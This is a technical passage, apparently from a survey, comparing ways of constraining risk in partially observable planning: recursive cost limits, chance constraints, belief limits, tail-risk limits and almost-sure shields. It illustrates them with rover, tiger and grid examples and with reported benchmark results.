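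A third theorem concerns repeating this step from imperfect initial values. If those values correctly separate the pairs that have an admissible policy from those that don't, the remaining problem is ordinary reward maximisation over the allowed actions, and repeating the step converges to the unique best value. Much of the difficulty is therefore in finding which pairs have an admissible policy. The planner must also treat the same belief with two different allowances as two situations, so it has more situations to plan for.

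### Limits that forget past spending

A simpler rule would set the same threshold in every state and not track how much of the limit has been used. Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2021), in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show how this can fail in a problem with visible states. An agent stands near a hazard on its left, with its goal two steps away on the right. Each move goes the wrong way with probability 0.3, and the middle square often sends the agent back. Ending the task quickly earns more reward, so the agent prefers to go left if the rule allows it. The threshold on the probability of hitting the hazard is 0.85.

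If the agent always goes right, its risk is about 0.59. Going left once and then right for ever has a risk of about 0.82, so a learning algorithm classifies left as allowed and switches to it. Always going left has a risk of about 0.89, which is too high, so the algorithm switches back to right. Left is then classified as allowed again, and the algorithm oscillates for ever. Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki prevent this by accumulating the constraints, so that an action that has failed the test once stays forbidden.

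*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) also studies visible states and sets a threshold θ(s) for each state s. After every reachable history, the expected future cost must be at most the threshold for the current state. Past costs do not count, so an agent cannot save unused allowance for later, and one that has already incurred high costs gets the same allowance as if the process had just begun. This suits a robot entering a crowded area, because a safe journey so far does not justify more danger to the people nearby.

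The agent may need to remember its past even when the limit must hold again after every observation. In one of Gan and Mandal's examples, the process starts in one of two states with equal probability and then moves to a third, where a risky action earns a reward of 1 at a cost of 1. The threshold is 0 in one starting state and 1 in the other. A policy that looks only at the current state can never take the risky action, so it earns nothing, while one that remembers where it started can take the action in half of all runs and earn γ/2.

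Finding even a nearly optimal policy without memory is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Policies with memory are easier to find. For each state, Gan and Mandal's algorithm computes the set of pairs of future reward and future cost that some policy can achieve while respecting all the later thresholds. It starts with a set large enough to contain all these pairs and repeatedly removes unachievable ones. The agent then remembers one target pair from step to step instead of its whole history. For a fixed discount factor, the algorithm runs in polynomial time and finds a policy whose reward is within any chosen margin of the best and whose violations are no larger than another chosen margin. The result does not cover hidden states, where there are infinitely many beliefs to consider.

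### Planning and results with hidden states

Ho and colleagues wrote a planner called ARCS for problems with hidden states. It builds a tree of histories and stores at each node a belief, an allowance, and upper and lower bounds on the achievable reward and cost. Beyond the tree, it uses a policy computed in advance to minimize cost. If that policy costs at most Cₘₐₓ per step, it can run forever within an allowance of Cₘₐₓ / (1 − γ). A smaller allowance guarantees only a finite number of steps, unless the policy's remaining cost is zero.

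The planner repeatedly extends the tree, updates its bounds and prunes actions that are inadmissible or certainly worse than another action. It stops and returns a policy only when that policy is admissible forever and its reward is close enough to the best possible. On some problems, it may never stop.

Ho and colleagues compared ARCS with column generation, which mixes whole policies to meet a limit on the average. They also ran a version that replanned after every step with an updated belief and allowance. The tasks were the cave variant described above, three sizes of a rover problem with rocks of unknown quality, a "tiger" problem and a larger cave. In the tiger problem, an agent listens for a tiger before opening one of two doors, and each listen costs 1. A run counted as a violation if the remaining allowance ever fell below zero.

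| Task and limit | Column generation: violations, reward | With replanning: violations, reward | ARCS: violations, reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cave variant, 5 | 51%, 12.00 | 0%, 6.12 | 0%, 10.00 |
| Tiger, 3 | 75%, −1.69 | 14%, −2.98 | 0%, −5.75 |
| Rocks, small, 1 | 51%, 10.43 | 78%, 1.68 | 0%, 6.52 |
| Rocks, medium, 1 | 41%, 11.98 | 18%, 9.64 | 0%, 11.77 |
| Rocks, large, 1 | 36%, 10.78 | 20%, 11.17 | 0%, 6.61 |
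| Larger cave, 1 | 50%, 1.61 | 31%, 1.22 | 0%, 1.03 |

The larger cave has three tunnels, with rewards of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5 at their ends. Rocks block the first with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.4, but never the third. Column generation sent the rover down the first tunnel 51% of the time, even when it had observed rocks there. ARCS never used that tunnel and chose between the other two according to what the rover observed. Its average cost was 0.44, compared with 1.01 for column generation.

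The violation rates show that self-destruction is common, but the comparison favors ARCS because it measures whether a policy breaks the recursive constraint, which ARCS enforces and column generation does not try to meet. By its own standard, column generation did well. Its average cost was close to the limit on five of the six tasks and about half the limit on the small rocks problem. The results with replanning are more informative because that version tracked the remaining allowance. It still had violations on five of the six tasks, and on four of those it also earned less reward than column generation without replanning.

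The rewards also overstate the effect of the recursive constraint in some tasks. Ho and colleagues raised the limit to 1,000, effectively removing it, and gave each planner 300 seconds on the medium rocks problem. ARCS reached a guaranteed reward of 14.9, while a standard planner for unconstrained POMDPs reached 23.9. Some of the reward that ARCS loses on the larger problems may therefore come from a slower search. In the cave variant, which is small enough to check by hand, the constraint causes the entire fall from 12 to 10.

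### A separate price for each history

ARCS plans in advance, while *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent* (Stocco, Chundi and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to tree searches that plan while the agent acts. The earlier search by Lee, Kim and colleagues uses one Lagrange multiplier λ for the whole tree, which Stocco and colleagues consider short-sighted. In their example, the best plan begins with an action that can lead either to a plan over the limit or to a good plan within it. If λ is high, the search avoids that action and chooses a safe plan with little reward. If λ is low, the search takes the action but then chooses the plan over the limit, so finding the best plan requires different values of λ at different points.

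They therefore give each history its own multiplier λ(h), which starts at the value of the history before it. During each simulation, the search passes the remaining allowance forward, subtracting the estimated cost of the action and dividing by γ as in the recursive constraint. It then adjusts the local price:

λ(h) ← max(0, λ(h) + α(Q_C(h,a) − d(h))),

where d(h) is the remaining allowance and the other symbols are as in the earlier search. If the expected future cost is too high after one observation, the price rises there and nowhere else. Formally, the search still aims to meet a limit on the average from the start. But every observation receives the same allowance, so the local prices push against self-destruction, and Stocco and colleagues note that the method could also plan for recursively constrained POMDPs.

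On the paper's version of the tiger problem, with a limit of 0.9, local prices reduced the share of runs that exceeded the limit from 59% to 27%, but also lowered the average reward from −4.83 to −16.17. The average cost was already within the limit without local prices, at 0.66, and fell to 0.30 with them, so by the ordinary standard they made the agent needlessly cautious. In a task where a robot must find its position before heading for a goal, the share of runs that exceeded the limit fell from 10% to 2%, with little change in reward. The search spent 63% of its simulations on the best first move, up from 49%.

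Local multipliers did not help in a carbon storage problem with a limit of zero. Eight of ten runs exceeded the limit with a single multiplier, and nine of ten did with local ones. Stocco and colleagues explain that when no cost is acceptable, one high multiplier is right everywhere. Local multipliers also take longer to settle because each must converge separately, and a search that stops early still has no safety guarantee.

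### The case for a single limit

The obvious reply to Ho and colleagues is that a budget limits the average cost. A road authority that pools its money across bridges would gain nothing from a rule against spending more on the worst one. The same applies to a company with a thousand rovers in separate caves. If the rovers all take a reading and always enter tunnel A, the company can expect a total reward of about 12,000 and damage of about 5,000. Under the recursive constraint, it can expect a reward of about 11,000 and damage of about 1,000. If the company has already set aside 5,000 for repairs, the constraint makes it give up about 1,000 in reward and leave about 4,000 of its budget unused.

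The plan with a single limit can also be made consistent over time. Chong and colleagues prove that the rest of an optimal plan remains optimal at each later state if the limit there accounts for what the plan does elsewhere. In Haviv's example, the agent that reaches the choice should apply a limit of 5%, not 12.5%. On this view, the rover that replans after "rocky" is wrong to use a limit of 5, because its plan had set aside 8.

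*A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) turns this bookkeeping into a planning method for problems with visible states. The remaining allowance becomes part of the state, and at each step the planner chooses an action and a new allowance for every possible outcome. When the limit is on an average cost, the new allowances can differ as long as their average plus the cost just incurred does not exceed the current allowance. In the rover example, an allowance of 5 becomes 8 after "rocky" and 2 after "smooth", whereas the method of Ho and colleagues would keep it at 5 in both cases.

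Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara (2022), in *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation*, reach a similar result for a limit on the expected value of a final outcome. They add a running limit that changes with new information but stays the same on average, and require the final outcome to be within it with certainty. In the rover's case, the running limit would start at 5, move to 8 or 2 depending on the reading, and end at 10 if the rocks appear or 0 if they do not, and the damage would never exceed it.

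These methods deal with the complaint about replanning, but they do nothing about self-destruction, because they give the rover an allowance of 8 just when it has reason to expect damage. The disagreement is about whether runs that did not happen should count. Chong and colleagues cite operations researcher Alexander Shapiro's principle that decisions should not depend on scenarios the decision-maker already knows cannot happen. For the company with a thousand rovers, the lucky scenarios do happen to other rovers, and the low damage in those runs offsets the high damage in the unlucky ones. A company with one rover has no other runs to average over, so the "smooth" reading it could have received does not reduce the damage to its wheels.

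The recursive constraint can become impossible to satisfy after a bad observation. In Haviv's example, half of all runs enter a region with 20% bad states whatever the agent does. If a limit of 12.5% applied again once the agent was in that region, no policy would satisfy it. Chong and colleagues conclude that constraints should cover only what the agent can still control, and they would drop the limit there. When ARCS finds no admissible action, it chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, but it cannot then certify the plan. The recursive constraint can also make an agent better off without a reading, since a rover with its sensor off is allowed to enter tunnel A at an expected cost of exactly 5.

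A limit repeated after every observation is still a limit on expected cost, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. The recursively constrained rover still enters tunnel A after "smooth", with a 20% chance of damage at twice the limit. Ho and colleagues also acknowledge that a limit on probability may be preferable for some applications.

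## The view that the probability of a violation should be limited

Steady wear and a rare disaster can have the same average cost. A rover that suffers 1 unit of damage on every run has the same expected damage as one that suffers 100 units in one run out of a hundred. An operator who can afford new wheels but not a new rover needs to limit how often the disaster happens, and a chance constraint does this. The designer lists the outcomes that count as violations and sets Δ, the highest acceptable probability that at least one of them occurs during a run.

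Engineers often state safety requirements in this form. *ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) points out that aviation and finance work with target failure probabilities, which a designer can use directly as Δ. The alternative is to subtract a large penalty from the reward for each failure. *An Online Algorithm for Constrained POMDPs* (Undurti and How, 2010) found that this leads to poor solutions even in a fairly simple planning problem.

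Limiting the probability of a violation requires only a small formal change. *Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP* defines the chance-constrained problem with a set of risky states in place of the cost function, and a bound on the probability of entering any of them in place of the cost budget. A limit on total damage fits this definition if the state includes the damage so far. As Poupart and colleagues noted, an expected-cost limit can also bound the probability of a violation if each run ends at its first violation. If a run can continue, the two limits differ, because later violations add to the expected cost but not to the probability that at least one occurs.

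### How risk builds up over a run

Execution risk, er(b), is the probability that at least one violation occurs between now and the end of the run, given the current belief b and the policy. Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016), in *RAO*, derived it for POMDPs. It splits into the risk at the current step and the risk at later beliefs:

er(b) = r(b) + (1 − r(b)) · Σₒ Pr(o | b, a, safe so far) · er(b′ₒ)

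Here r(b) is the probability that the current state is a violation, and 1 − r(b) is the share of runs that are still safe. For those runs, the formula averages the later risk over the possible observations o, each leading to a new belief b′ₒ. The observation probabilities and the new beliefs both come from the safe part of b, which the planner gets by setting the probability of every violating state to zero and rescaling the rest to add up to 1.

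This last step matters because survival gives evidence about the hidden state. Suppose a rover must cross two stretches of ground, which are either both loose or both firm, with equal probability. Each stretch of loose ground breaks a wheel with probability 0.2, and firm ground never does. The risk on the first stretch is 0.1. If the wheels survive it, the probability of loose ground falls to 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.9 = 0.444, so the risk on the second stretch is 0.089. The execution risk is therefore 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.089 = 0.18. A planner that kept the original belief would get 0.19. Adding the two risks of 0.1 would give 0.20, which is the average number of breakages if the rover could continue after the first one.

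*Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018) classes Undurti and How's limit as a limit on an expected cost rather than on a probability. The split by survival also works when the state is visible. *Dual Formulation for Chance Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path* (2023) uses it to write the total risk as a weighted sum of how often each state-action pair occurs, so an integer linear program can find the best policy.

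### The rover with a 10% limit

For the rover in the cave, a violation means driving over rocks. If it enters tunnel A with probability p after "smooth" and q after "rocky", the probability of damage is 0.1p + 0.4q and the expected reward is 10 + p + q. If the probability of damage, calculated at the start, is limited to 0.1, the best plan is to always enter after "smooth" and never after "rocky". The probability of damage is then 0.1 and the expected reward is 11. With the sensor off, entering tunnel A has a 0.5 probability of damage, so the rover may enter it with probability at most 0.2, for an expected reward of 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 10 = 10.4.

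Because rocks always do 10 damage, the chance constraint in this cave is equivalent to a limit of 1 on expected damage. It also has the weakness that Ho and colleagues found in limits on averages, since a limit computed only once, at the start, can permit an almost certain violation after an unlikely observation.

Applying the 10% limit again after the reading is much stricter. The risk in tunnel A is 0.2 even after "smooth", so the rover could enter it only half the time after "smooth" and one time in eight after "rocky". Its reward would fall to 10.625. A rover that cannot randomise would always have to take tunnel B. At some limits, repeating the limit in this way also means that the rover would do better with its sensor off.

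### Pruning plans that are too risky

Undurti and How's planner searches a fixed number of steps ahead while the agent is running. At the last step of the search, it estimates the remaining cost from a cautious policy computed in advance, and it discards branches that look unsafe. Its policies were comparable to those of a planner that computes its whole policy beforehand.

Santana and colleagues' planner, RAO*, uses two optimistic estimates. *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes how it gradually builds a graph whose nodes are beliefs. An estimate of the reward directs the search towards promising plans, while an estimate of the risk that is never too high lets the planner discard plans early. Suppose that observation i has probability wᵢ, and that the risk after each other observation j is at least lⱼ. The risk after observation i can then be at most

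[(Δ − r(b)) / (1 − r(b)) − Σⱼ wⱼ lⱼ] / wᵢ.

If the true risk there is certain to be higher, the plan cannot meet the limit. In the rover example with a 10% limit, tunnel B is safe after either reading, so the lowest possible risk after each is 0. If the risk after one reading is 0, the risk after the other can be at most 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. Entering tunnel A after "smooth" just passes this test, but entering it after "rocky" fails because the risk is 0.8.

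*Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (Zhitnikov and Indelman, 2023) points out that a plan can pass this test and still be unacceptable. With a limit of 40%, the risk after either reading can be at most 80%, so the rover could enter tunnel A after "smooth" or after "rocky". If it entered after both readings, however, its total risk would be 50%, which is over the limit. The planner must therefore check the remaining plans against the overall limit.

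RAO* returns deterministic policies for a fixed number of steps. With the sensor off and a 10% limit, it would have to return the policy of taking tunnel B, which earns 10, while a randomised policy earns 10.4. Santana and colleagues tested it on restoring a power supply after faults and on planning for autonomous science agents.

*Online Risk-Bounded Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Dynamic Environments* (Huang, Hong and colleagues, 2019) uses RAO* to drive a simulated car that sees where other vehicles are but has to infer what their drivers intend. In 1,000 left turns across oncoming traffic, with the probability of a violation limited to 0.1%, the car had no collisions and took 8.64 seconds on average. A planner that always treated the other driver as equally likely to continue or yield was also safe but took 9.60 seconds. One that assumed the driver would yield took 4.80 seconds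 but succeeded only 56.8% of the time. In a lane-changing task, raising the limit from 0.1% to 1% reduced the average time from 24.67 to 23.19 seconds and the success rate from 100% to 99.8%.

These limits apply only to a short part of a journey, because the planner looks two manoeuvres ahead and renews the limit every time it replans. If a car faced a separate 1% risk in each of 20 windows, its total risk would be about 18%. The tests also cannot confirm the stricter limit, because 1,000 turns without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 0.3%.

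### Estimating failure with a neural network

Long problems with many possible beliefs are too large for this kind of search. ConstrainedZero replaces much of it with a neural network. The network takes a belief, summarized by its mean and spread, and outputs the expected future reward, a preference among actions, and the probability of failure from that belief onward. To train it, Moss and colleagues run many simulated episodes, record whether each one ends in failure, and use the results to improve the network before the next round.

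During a run, the planner searches ahead from its current belief. For each action it combines the immediate failure probability p with the network's estimate of later failure, p′:

F = p + (1 − p) p′

This treats immediate and later failures as independent. In the loose-ground example, it would give 0.19 instead of 0.18 if the belief did not account for the wheels' survival. The planner can also discount p′ to give later failures less weight.

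The planner then chooses among actions whose F is below a threshold. Each belief in the search has its own threshold, which starts at the target Δ. When the planner tries an action whose estimate is above the threshold, the threshold rises by η(1 − Δ), where η is a step size. Otherwise it falls by ηΔ. With a target of 1%, one rise is 99 times as large as one fall. The threshold stays between the lowest and highest estimates among the actions tried, so at least one action is always available. To select an action, the planner uses the higher of the adapted threshold and Δ.

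Moss and colleagues define their limit from the initial belief, but their search applies its thresholds at each belief. A fixed threshold of 10% would stop the rover from entering tunnel A after "smooth", even though that plan meets the limit when measured from the initial belief. A threshold that has risen to 20% would allow it. But a rising threshold can also allow more risk than the designer specified, and Moss and colleagues acknowledge that the actual failure rate may deviate from the target.

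They ran 100 tests on each of three problems. In the first, an agent must stop near the origin of a line, but can locate itself accurately only near a light some distance away. Stopping in the wrong place counts as a failure. In the second, one aircraft must avoid another while giving few alerts and rarely reversing its manoeuvres. In the third, an operator injects carbon dioxide underground, and any leak counts as a failure.

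| Problem and limit | ConstrainedZero: failures, reward | Fixed threshold: failures, reward | Search without the network: failures, reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping at the origin, 1% | 1%, 13.07 | 66%, 27.47 | 1%, 1.86 |
| Avoiding an aircraft, 1% | 0%, −0.74 | 3%, −1.00 | 32%, 0.00 |
| Storing carbon dioxide, 5% | 5%, 2.62 | 69%, 6.18 | 100%, 6.87 |

Surprisingly, a fixed threshold led to many more failures than one that can rise, probably because the search gives every action above the threshold a score of zero. If all the actions are above it, a slightly risky one gets the same score as a disastrous one.

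The results for ConstrainedZero are close to the targets, but 100 runs cannot establish a failure rate of 1%. Even with no failures in 100 runs, the true rate could be about 3%. The evidence that ConstrainedZero saves tuning is stronger. On the problem of stopping at the origin, Moss and colleagues compared it with BetaZero, the planner it extends, using failure penalties from 10 to 1,000. ConstrainedZero achieved a better combination of reward and safety than BetaZero did with any of those penalties.

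### Limiting what the agent may come to believe

Zhitnikov and Indelman object that a chance constraint averages over observations. In their example, an action has three equally likely observations, after which the agent is safe with probability 0.1, 1.0 and 1.0. The average is 0.7, so the action meets a requirement of 70% safety. But in a third of cases, the agent will be 90% likely to be unsafe.

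They therefore put the limit on the sequence of beliefs. The inner requirement is that under every belief in the sequence, the probability of being in a safe state is at least δ. The outer requirement is that the agent's future observations produce such a sequence with probability at least 1 − ε. In the example, with δ = 0.7, the action fails if ε is 0 and passes if ε is at least one third.

The inner requirement can also be about something other than safety. For example, requiring the agent's total information gain over the sequence to exceed some amount gives an exploring robot a rule for when to stop.

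The planner can check the outer requirement quickly. If it samples 100 sequences and ε is 0.1, it can accept a plan once 90 have passed and reject it once 11 have failed. If ε is 0, it can discard an action after a single unsafe belief, and the remaining actions need no further check. The planner can also use the same simulated observations for reward and safety. An ordinary chance constraint needs different observation probabilities for each, because it carries only the safe part of the belief forward.

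In tests where a robot steered past an obstacle to a goal, Zhitnikov and Indelman set ε to 0 and compared the belief limit with a chance constraint. When the robot planned one step ahead with δ = 0.9, it collided in 2 of 50 trials under the belief limit and 19 under the chance constraint. With δ = 0.7, it collided in 7 and 39. The belief limit lowered the average reward, which was −192 compared with −176 at δ = 0.9. When the robot planned two steps ahead, the safety advantage mostly disappeared. It collided in 5 trials under the belief limit and 7 under a fast approximation of the chance constraint with δ = 0.9, and in 7 and 5 with δ = 0.8. The belief limit had a clearer advantage in speed, since planning with a more exact version of the chance constraint took more than four times as long. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (Zhitnikov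 and Indelman, 2024) later adapted belief limits to a tree search that can stop at any time and return an action.

Zhitnikov and Indelman also criticize ordinary chance constraints for becoming harder to meet as the plan gets longer. If each step is 95% safe given that the earlier ones were, a ten-step plan is only about 60% safe. This plan fails a 90% chance constraint but could satisfy a belief limit with δ = 0.9. For someone who cares whether a crash happens at all, the chance constraint gives the right result, because a belief limit only controls the danger at each moment, and the risk of a crash can still build up over a long plan.

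### Limiting the worst tail

A limit on conditional value at risk bounds the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes. Pariente and Indelman distinguish three distributions whose tail a planner can use. The first is the total cost of a run, which addresses bad runs but makes step-by-step planning difficult because the planner must track the whole distribution of totals. The second is the value of the next belief, which makes the agent pessimistic about what it will learn. The third is the immediate cost over the current belief, which makes the agent pessimistic about its current state.

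Their own method uses the immediate cost and works with any standard POMDP planner, because only the cost calculation changes. The method minimises the sum of these tail averages but sets no limit on them, so it makes an agent more careful without guaranteeing a particular level of safety.

In 500 runs of each of four simulated tasks, with α = 0.1, the change made two standard planners safer in every task. With one of those planners, a robot pushing an object past an obstacle averaged 1.66 collisions per run instead of 2.79, but reached its goal in 33% of runs instead of 64%. In a pursuit game, the average number of steps in dangerous areas fell from 4.03 to 0.04. Each such step gave a reward of 10 with probability 0.9 and a penalty of 90 otherwise. These average to zero, so an ordinary planner would not avoid the dangerous areas, and the result reflects the random penalty more than uncertainty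 about the state. Pariente and Indelman also warn that a tail average at each step may underestimate the risk of a whole run when costs at different steps tend to be high together.

### Four plans under four limits

The differences are easiest to see with plans that distribute their damage differently. Suppose that a violation means damage above 5, and that the rover learns nothing about its damage until the run is over. It has four possible plans:

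- Wear: it suffers 2 units of damage on every run.
- Breakage: it suffers 6 units in 10% of runs, without warning.
- Ignored warning: a warning appears in 10% of runs, the rover drives on, and half of those runs cause 6 units of damage.
- Wreck: it suffers 100 units in 1% of runs, without warning.

| Plan | Average damage, at most 1 | Chance of violation from the start, at most 5% | Chance of violation at any belief, at most 5% | Average damage in the worst 5% of runs, at most 10 |
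|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wear | 2, forbidden | 0% | 0% | 2 |
| Breakage | 0.6 | 10%, forbidden | 10%, forbidden | 6 |
| Ignored warning | 0.3 | 5% | 50%, forbidden | 6 |
| Wreck | 1 | 1% | 1% | 20, forbidden |

The belief limit in the table has δ = 0.95 and ε = 0. With ε = 0.1, it would accept the plan that ignores the warning, since only a tenth of runs reach the dangerous belief. The limit's effect also depends on when the rover discovers its damage. If the rover noticed a broken wheel at once, its belief would then assign zero probability to being safe, and a limit with ε = 0 would forbid every plan that could cause a violation. In that case, setting ε = 0.05 would make the limit equivalent to the ordinary chance constraint.

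### When violations differ in severity

The main objection to a probability limit is that it ignores how severe a violation is. The wreck is by far the worst outcome in the table, but the chance constraint allows it because 6 units and 100 units both count as one violation. In Moss and colleagues' carbon storage problem, a trace of escaped gas likewise counts as much as a major leak. The limit also gives no reason to contain the damage after a violation. Execution risk covers only the runs that are still safe, so a rover with one broken wheel can break the others without adding to it.

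This matters little when all violations are about equally bad, as with a collision between aircraft. When they are not, a designer can set several limits. *Dual Formulation for Chance Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path* allows a separate probability limit for each kind of risk. If the rover may exceed 5 units of damage in at most 5% of runs and 50 units in at most 0.1%, the wreck is no longer acceptable. The designer has to choose these thresholds but does not have to decide how many broken wheels are as bad as a lost rover.

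A limit on the tail average takes severity into account more smoothly. Zhitnikov and Indelman suggest using one as the inner requirement of a belief limit, applied to how far the robot may have strayed into an obstacle, so that a small chance of a deep collision counts for more than the same chance of a scrape. This requires a scale of harm, and within the tail, more severe harm is still allowed if it is rarer. For example, a wreck of 50 units in 1% of runs would just meet the limit in the table.

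A smaller tail leaves less room for that trade but is harder to estimate. In Pariente and Indelman's guarantee, the number of sampled states needed to represent a belief grows roughly with 1/α², so moving from the worst 10% to the worst 1% requires about 100 times as many. As the tail shrinks towards zero, its average approaches the worst possible damage, and limiting that average rules out any chance of damage above the limit.

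## The view that only actions with no chance of violation should be allowed

A limit on the probability of a violation still lets an agent risk some harm in return for reward, and small risks add up over many runs. If each run of a rover has a 0.1% chance of injuring someone, a company that makes 1,000 runs has about a 63% chance of causing at least one injury. Someone who thinks that no reward justifies such an injury would want an almost-sure constraint, which requires the probability of a violation to be zero on each run and so keeps it at zero over any number of runs.

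An almost-sure constraint also requires less knowledge. A designer needs to know only which events are possible to keep a risk at zero, whereas keeping it below 0.1% requires accurate probabilities for everything that could go wrong. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, count this as an advantage because precise probabilities are not always available.

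### Possible states in place of probabilities

The support of a belief is the set of states with probability above zero. Before the rover takes a reading of tunnel A, the support contains two states, "rocky" and "smooth". The reading changes the probability of rocks to 0.8 or 0.2, but both states remain possible because the sensor can be wrong in either direction. Entering tunnel A could cause damage whatever the reading, so the constraint rules it out. The rover takes tunnel B every time and earns 10.

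With a perfect sensor, a "smooth" reading would remove "rocky" from the support. The rover could then enter tunnel A in half of all runs, for an average reward of 11.

Even unlimited independent readings from the noisy sensor would not make tunnel A allowed. Once the rover had received five more "smooth" readings than "rocky" ones, the probability of rocks would be about 0.1%, which is still not zero. Choosing at random does not help either, because even an action that the rover takes one time in a thousand must have no chance of causing damage.

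The kind of error a sensor makes matters more than how often it makes it. Suppose a sensor always reads "rocky" in a rocky tunnel and 20% of the time in a smooth one. A "smooth" reading then proves the tunnel is smooth, so the rover can enter tunnel A in 40% of runs and earn 10.8 on average. A sensor whose only fault is to miss rocks one time in a million is far more accurate, but the rover earns only 10 with it because its "smooth" reading never rules out rocks. A free reading can never lower the reward under this constraint, since it can only remove states from the support.

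### Winning beliefs and winning regions

An action that carries no immediate risk can still leave an agent with only risky actions later. For example, a robot that drives too far from a fuel station may reach a point where every action risks an empty tank. Designers usually also want the agent to reach a goal, because an agent could often stay safe by doing nothing. Junges and colleagues therefore require that the probability of ever entering a bad state be zero and the probability of eventually reaching a goal state be one. They call a belief winning if some policy meets both requirements from that belief.

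If two beliefs have the same support, either both are winning or neither is. Anything that can go wrong from one can also go wrong from the other, only with a different probability. A planner can therefore replace the infinitely many beliefs with a finite number of supports. After action a and observation o, the support B becomes

B′ = {s′ : Z(s′,a,o) > 0 and T(s,a,s′) > 0 for some s in B}.

This is Bayes' rule with every probability reduced to "possible" or "impossible".

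A winning region is a set of winning supports. The largest one can be found by elimination:

1. List all the supports and remove every one that contains a bad state.
2. Remove any support at which every action could lead to a support that is no longer on the list.
3. Remove any support from which the remaining safe actions can never lead to the goal.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list stops changing.

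The difficulty is that the list can have up to 2ⁿ − 1 supports for a problem with n states. Junges and colleagues gave the task to a model checker, a program that verifies properties of this kind. It solved only three of their 12 test problems within the limits of 15 minutes and 6 gigabytes of memory.

Their faster method builds the region up from the goal without using the list. A solver for logical constraints searches for a policy that reacts only to the latest observation. The policy must choose at least one action for every observation, never reach a bad state, and have a path to the goal from every state it can reach. When the solver finds such a policy, the region grows to include the supports from which that policy wins.

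In the next round, a new policy may switch to one that the solver has already found. In one small maze, for example, three squares look identical, but the agent must go north from two of them and south from the third. No policy that reacts only to the latest observation can handle all three. The solver first finds a policy that wins from the squares to the north. It can then find a policy that goes north from the first two squares and switches to the earlier policy once the agent has moved.

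The search stops when the solver finds nothing new. Every support in the region is then certain to be winning. The region may not be the largest possible, because some supports need policies with more memory than the search allows, but in tests by Junges and colleagues it matched the largest region. The method finished each of the 12 problems in under 13 minutes, including one with 816 states and about 8 × 10²⁵ supports.

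### From a region to a shield

A shield uses the winning region to check each action before the agent takes it. It computes the supports the action could lead to, one for each possible observation, and allows the action only if all of them are in the region.

*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) gives the example of a robot on a slippery grid. Each move takes the robot one square with probability 0.8 and two squares with probability 0.2. The robot is in the top row, in either the second or the third column, and there is an obstacle in the fifth. A move east could leave it in the third, fourth or fifth column, so the shield blocks that move, and would block it even if the chance of moving two squares were one in a million.

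The agent can choose any of the allowed actions, so a shield can be combined with any planner or learning algorithm. The shield keeps the agent out of bad states and dead ends but does not guide it towards the goal. Junges and colleagues prove that the agent will still reach the goal with probability one if it never stops trying each allowed action, for example by choosing among them at random, although this may take arbitrarily long.

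### Shields on learning agents

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error, so without protection it must cause harm to learn which actions are harmful. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) tested shields on agents in six grid tasks. In two, a robot that is unsure of its position must get past obstacles, in one case without running out of fuel. In the others, the agent must avoid patrols, evade a faster robot, catch a robot before it escapes, or collect valuable rocks and leave dangerous ones. Computing the shields took 2 to 167 seconds.

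The table gives the number of violations for one learning algorithm, averaged over the six tasks. Training lasted 5,000 episodes, each with at most one violation. In two of the settings, Carr and colleagues removed the shield after 1,000 episodes, either all at once or by applying it less and less often.

| Setting | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
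| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

Some of the benefit of gradually removing the shield during training comes from the shield still being partly active. The low number of violations afterwards suggests that the agents had also learned to avoid the actions it used to block.

Carr and colleagues also gave some unshielded agents the current support as an extra input. These agents learned faster but still made unsafe choices. In one run of the obstacle task, such an agent estimated the value of moving south at 784 and of moving west at 733. It moved south twice and crashed, which incurred a penalty of 1,000. The estimate averaged over the positions where the robot might be, and moving south was good in most of them.

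Shields often also raised the reward, because an agent that cannot crash reaches the goal more often and so has more successes to learn from. In the obstacle task, a robot moving at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield but reached the goal after about 47 steps with one. The benefit was small in the task with the faster robot. Moving at random, that robot reached the goal in about 1% of episodes without a shield and 8% with one, and the shield mostly blocked actions that rarely led to a collision.

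### Shields on planners that search while acting

Sheng and colleagues added shields to a tree search that normally has no safety limit. They tried checking actions only at the start of each search, and then checking every action in the simulated futures as well. For large problems, they split the model into parts, such as the rooms of a building, and computed a winning region for each part, working back from the one that contains the goal. The table shows averages over ten runs with these divided shields. The robot never entered an unsafe state with either kind of check.

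| Task and number of states | No shield: unsafe visits, reward | Check at the start: reward | Check throughout: reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles, 82 | 1.9, 974 | 939 | 964 |
| Refuelling, 470 | 40.0, 742 | −260 | 761 |
| Refuelling, 1,081 | 192.1, −199 | −248 | 934 |
| Rocks, about 37,000 | 0.5, 1,013 | 407 | 1,092 |
| Rocks, about 1.2 million | 1.9, 1,008 | −119 | 540 |

Checking only at the start often gave poor rewards, because the search's estimate for each first move included futures that the shield would later block. Checking throughout removed those futures and gave higher rewards than searching without a shield in three of the five tasks. The full check took 0.28 seconds per step on the obstacle task, compared with 0.13 without a shield. On the larger refuelling task, it reduced the time from 1.54 to 0.62 seconds by cutting branches from the search.

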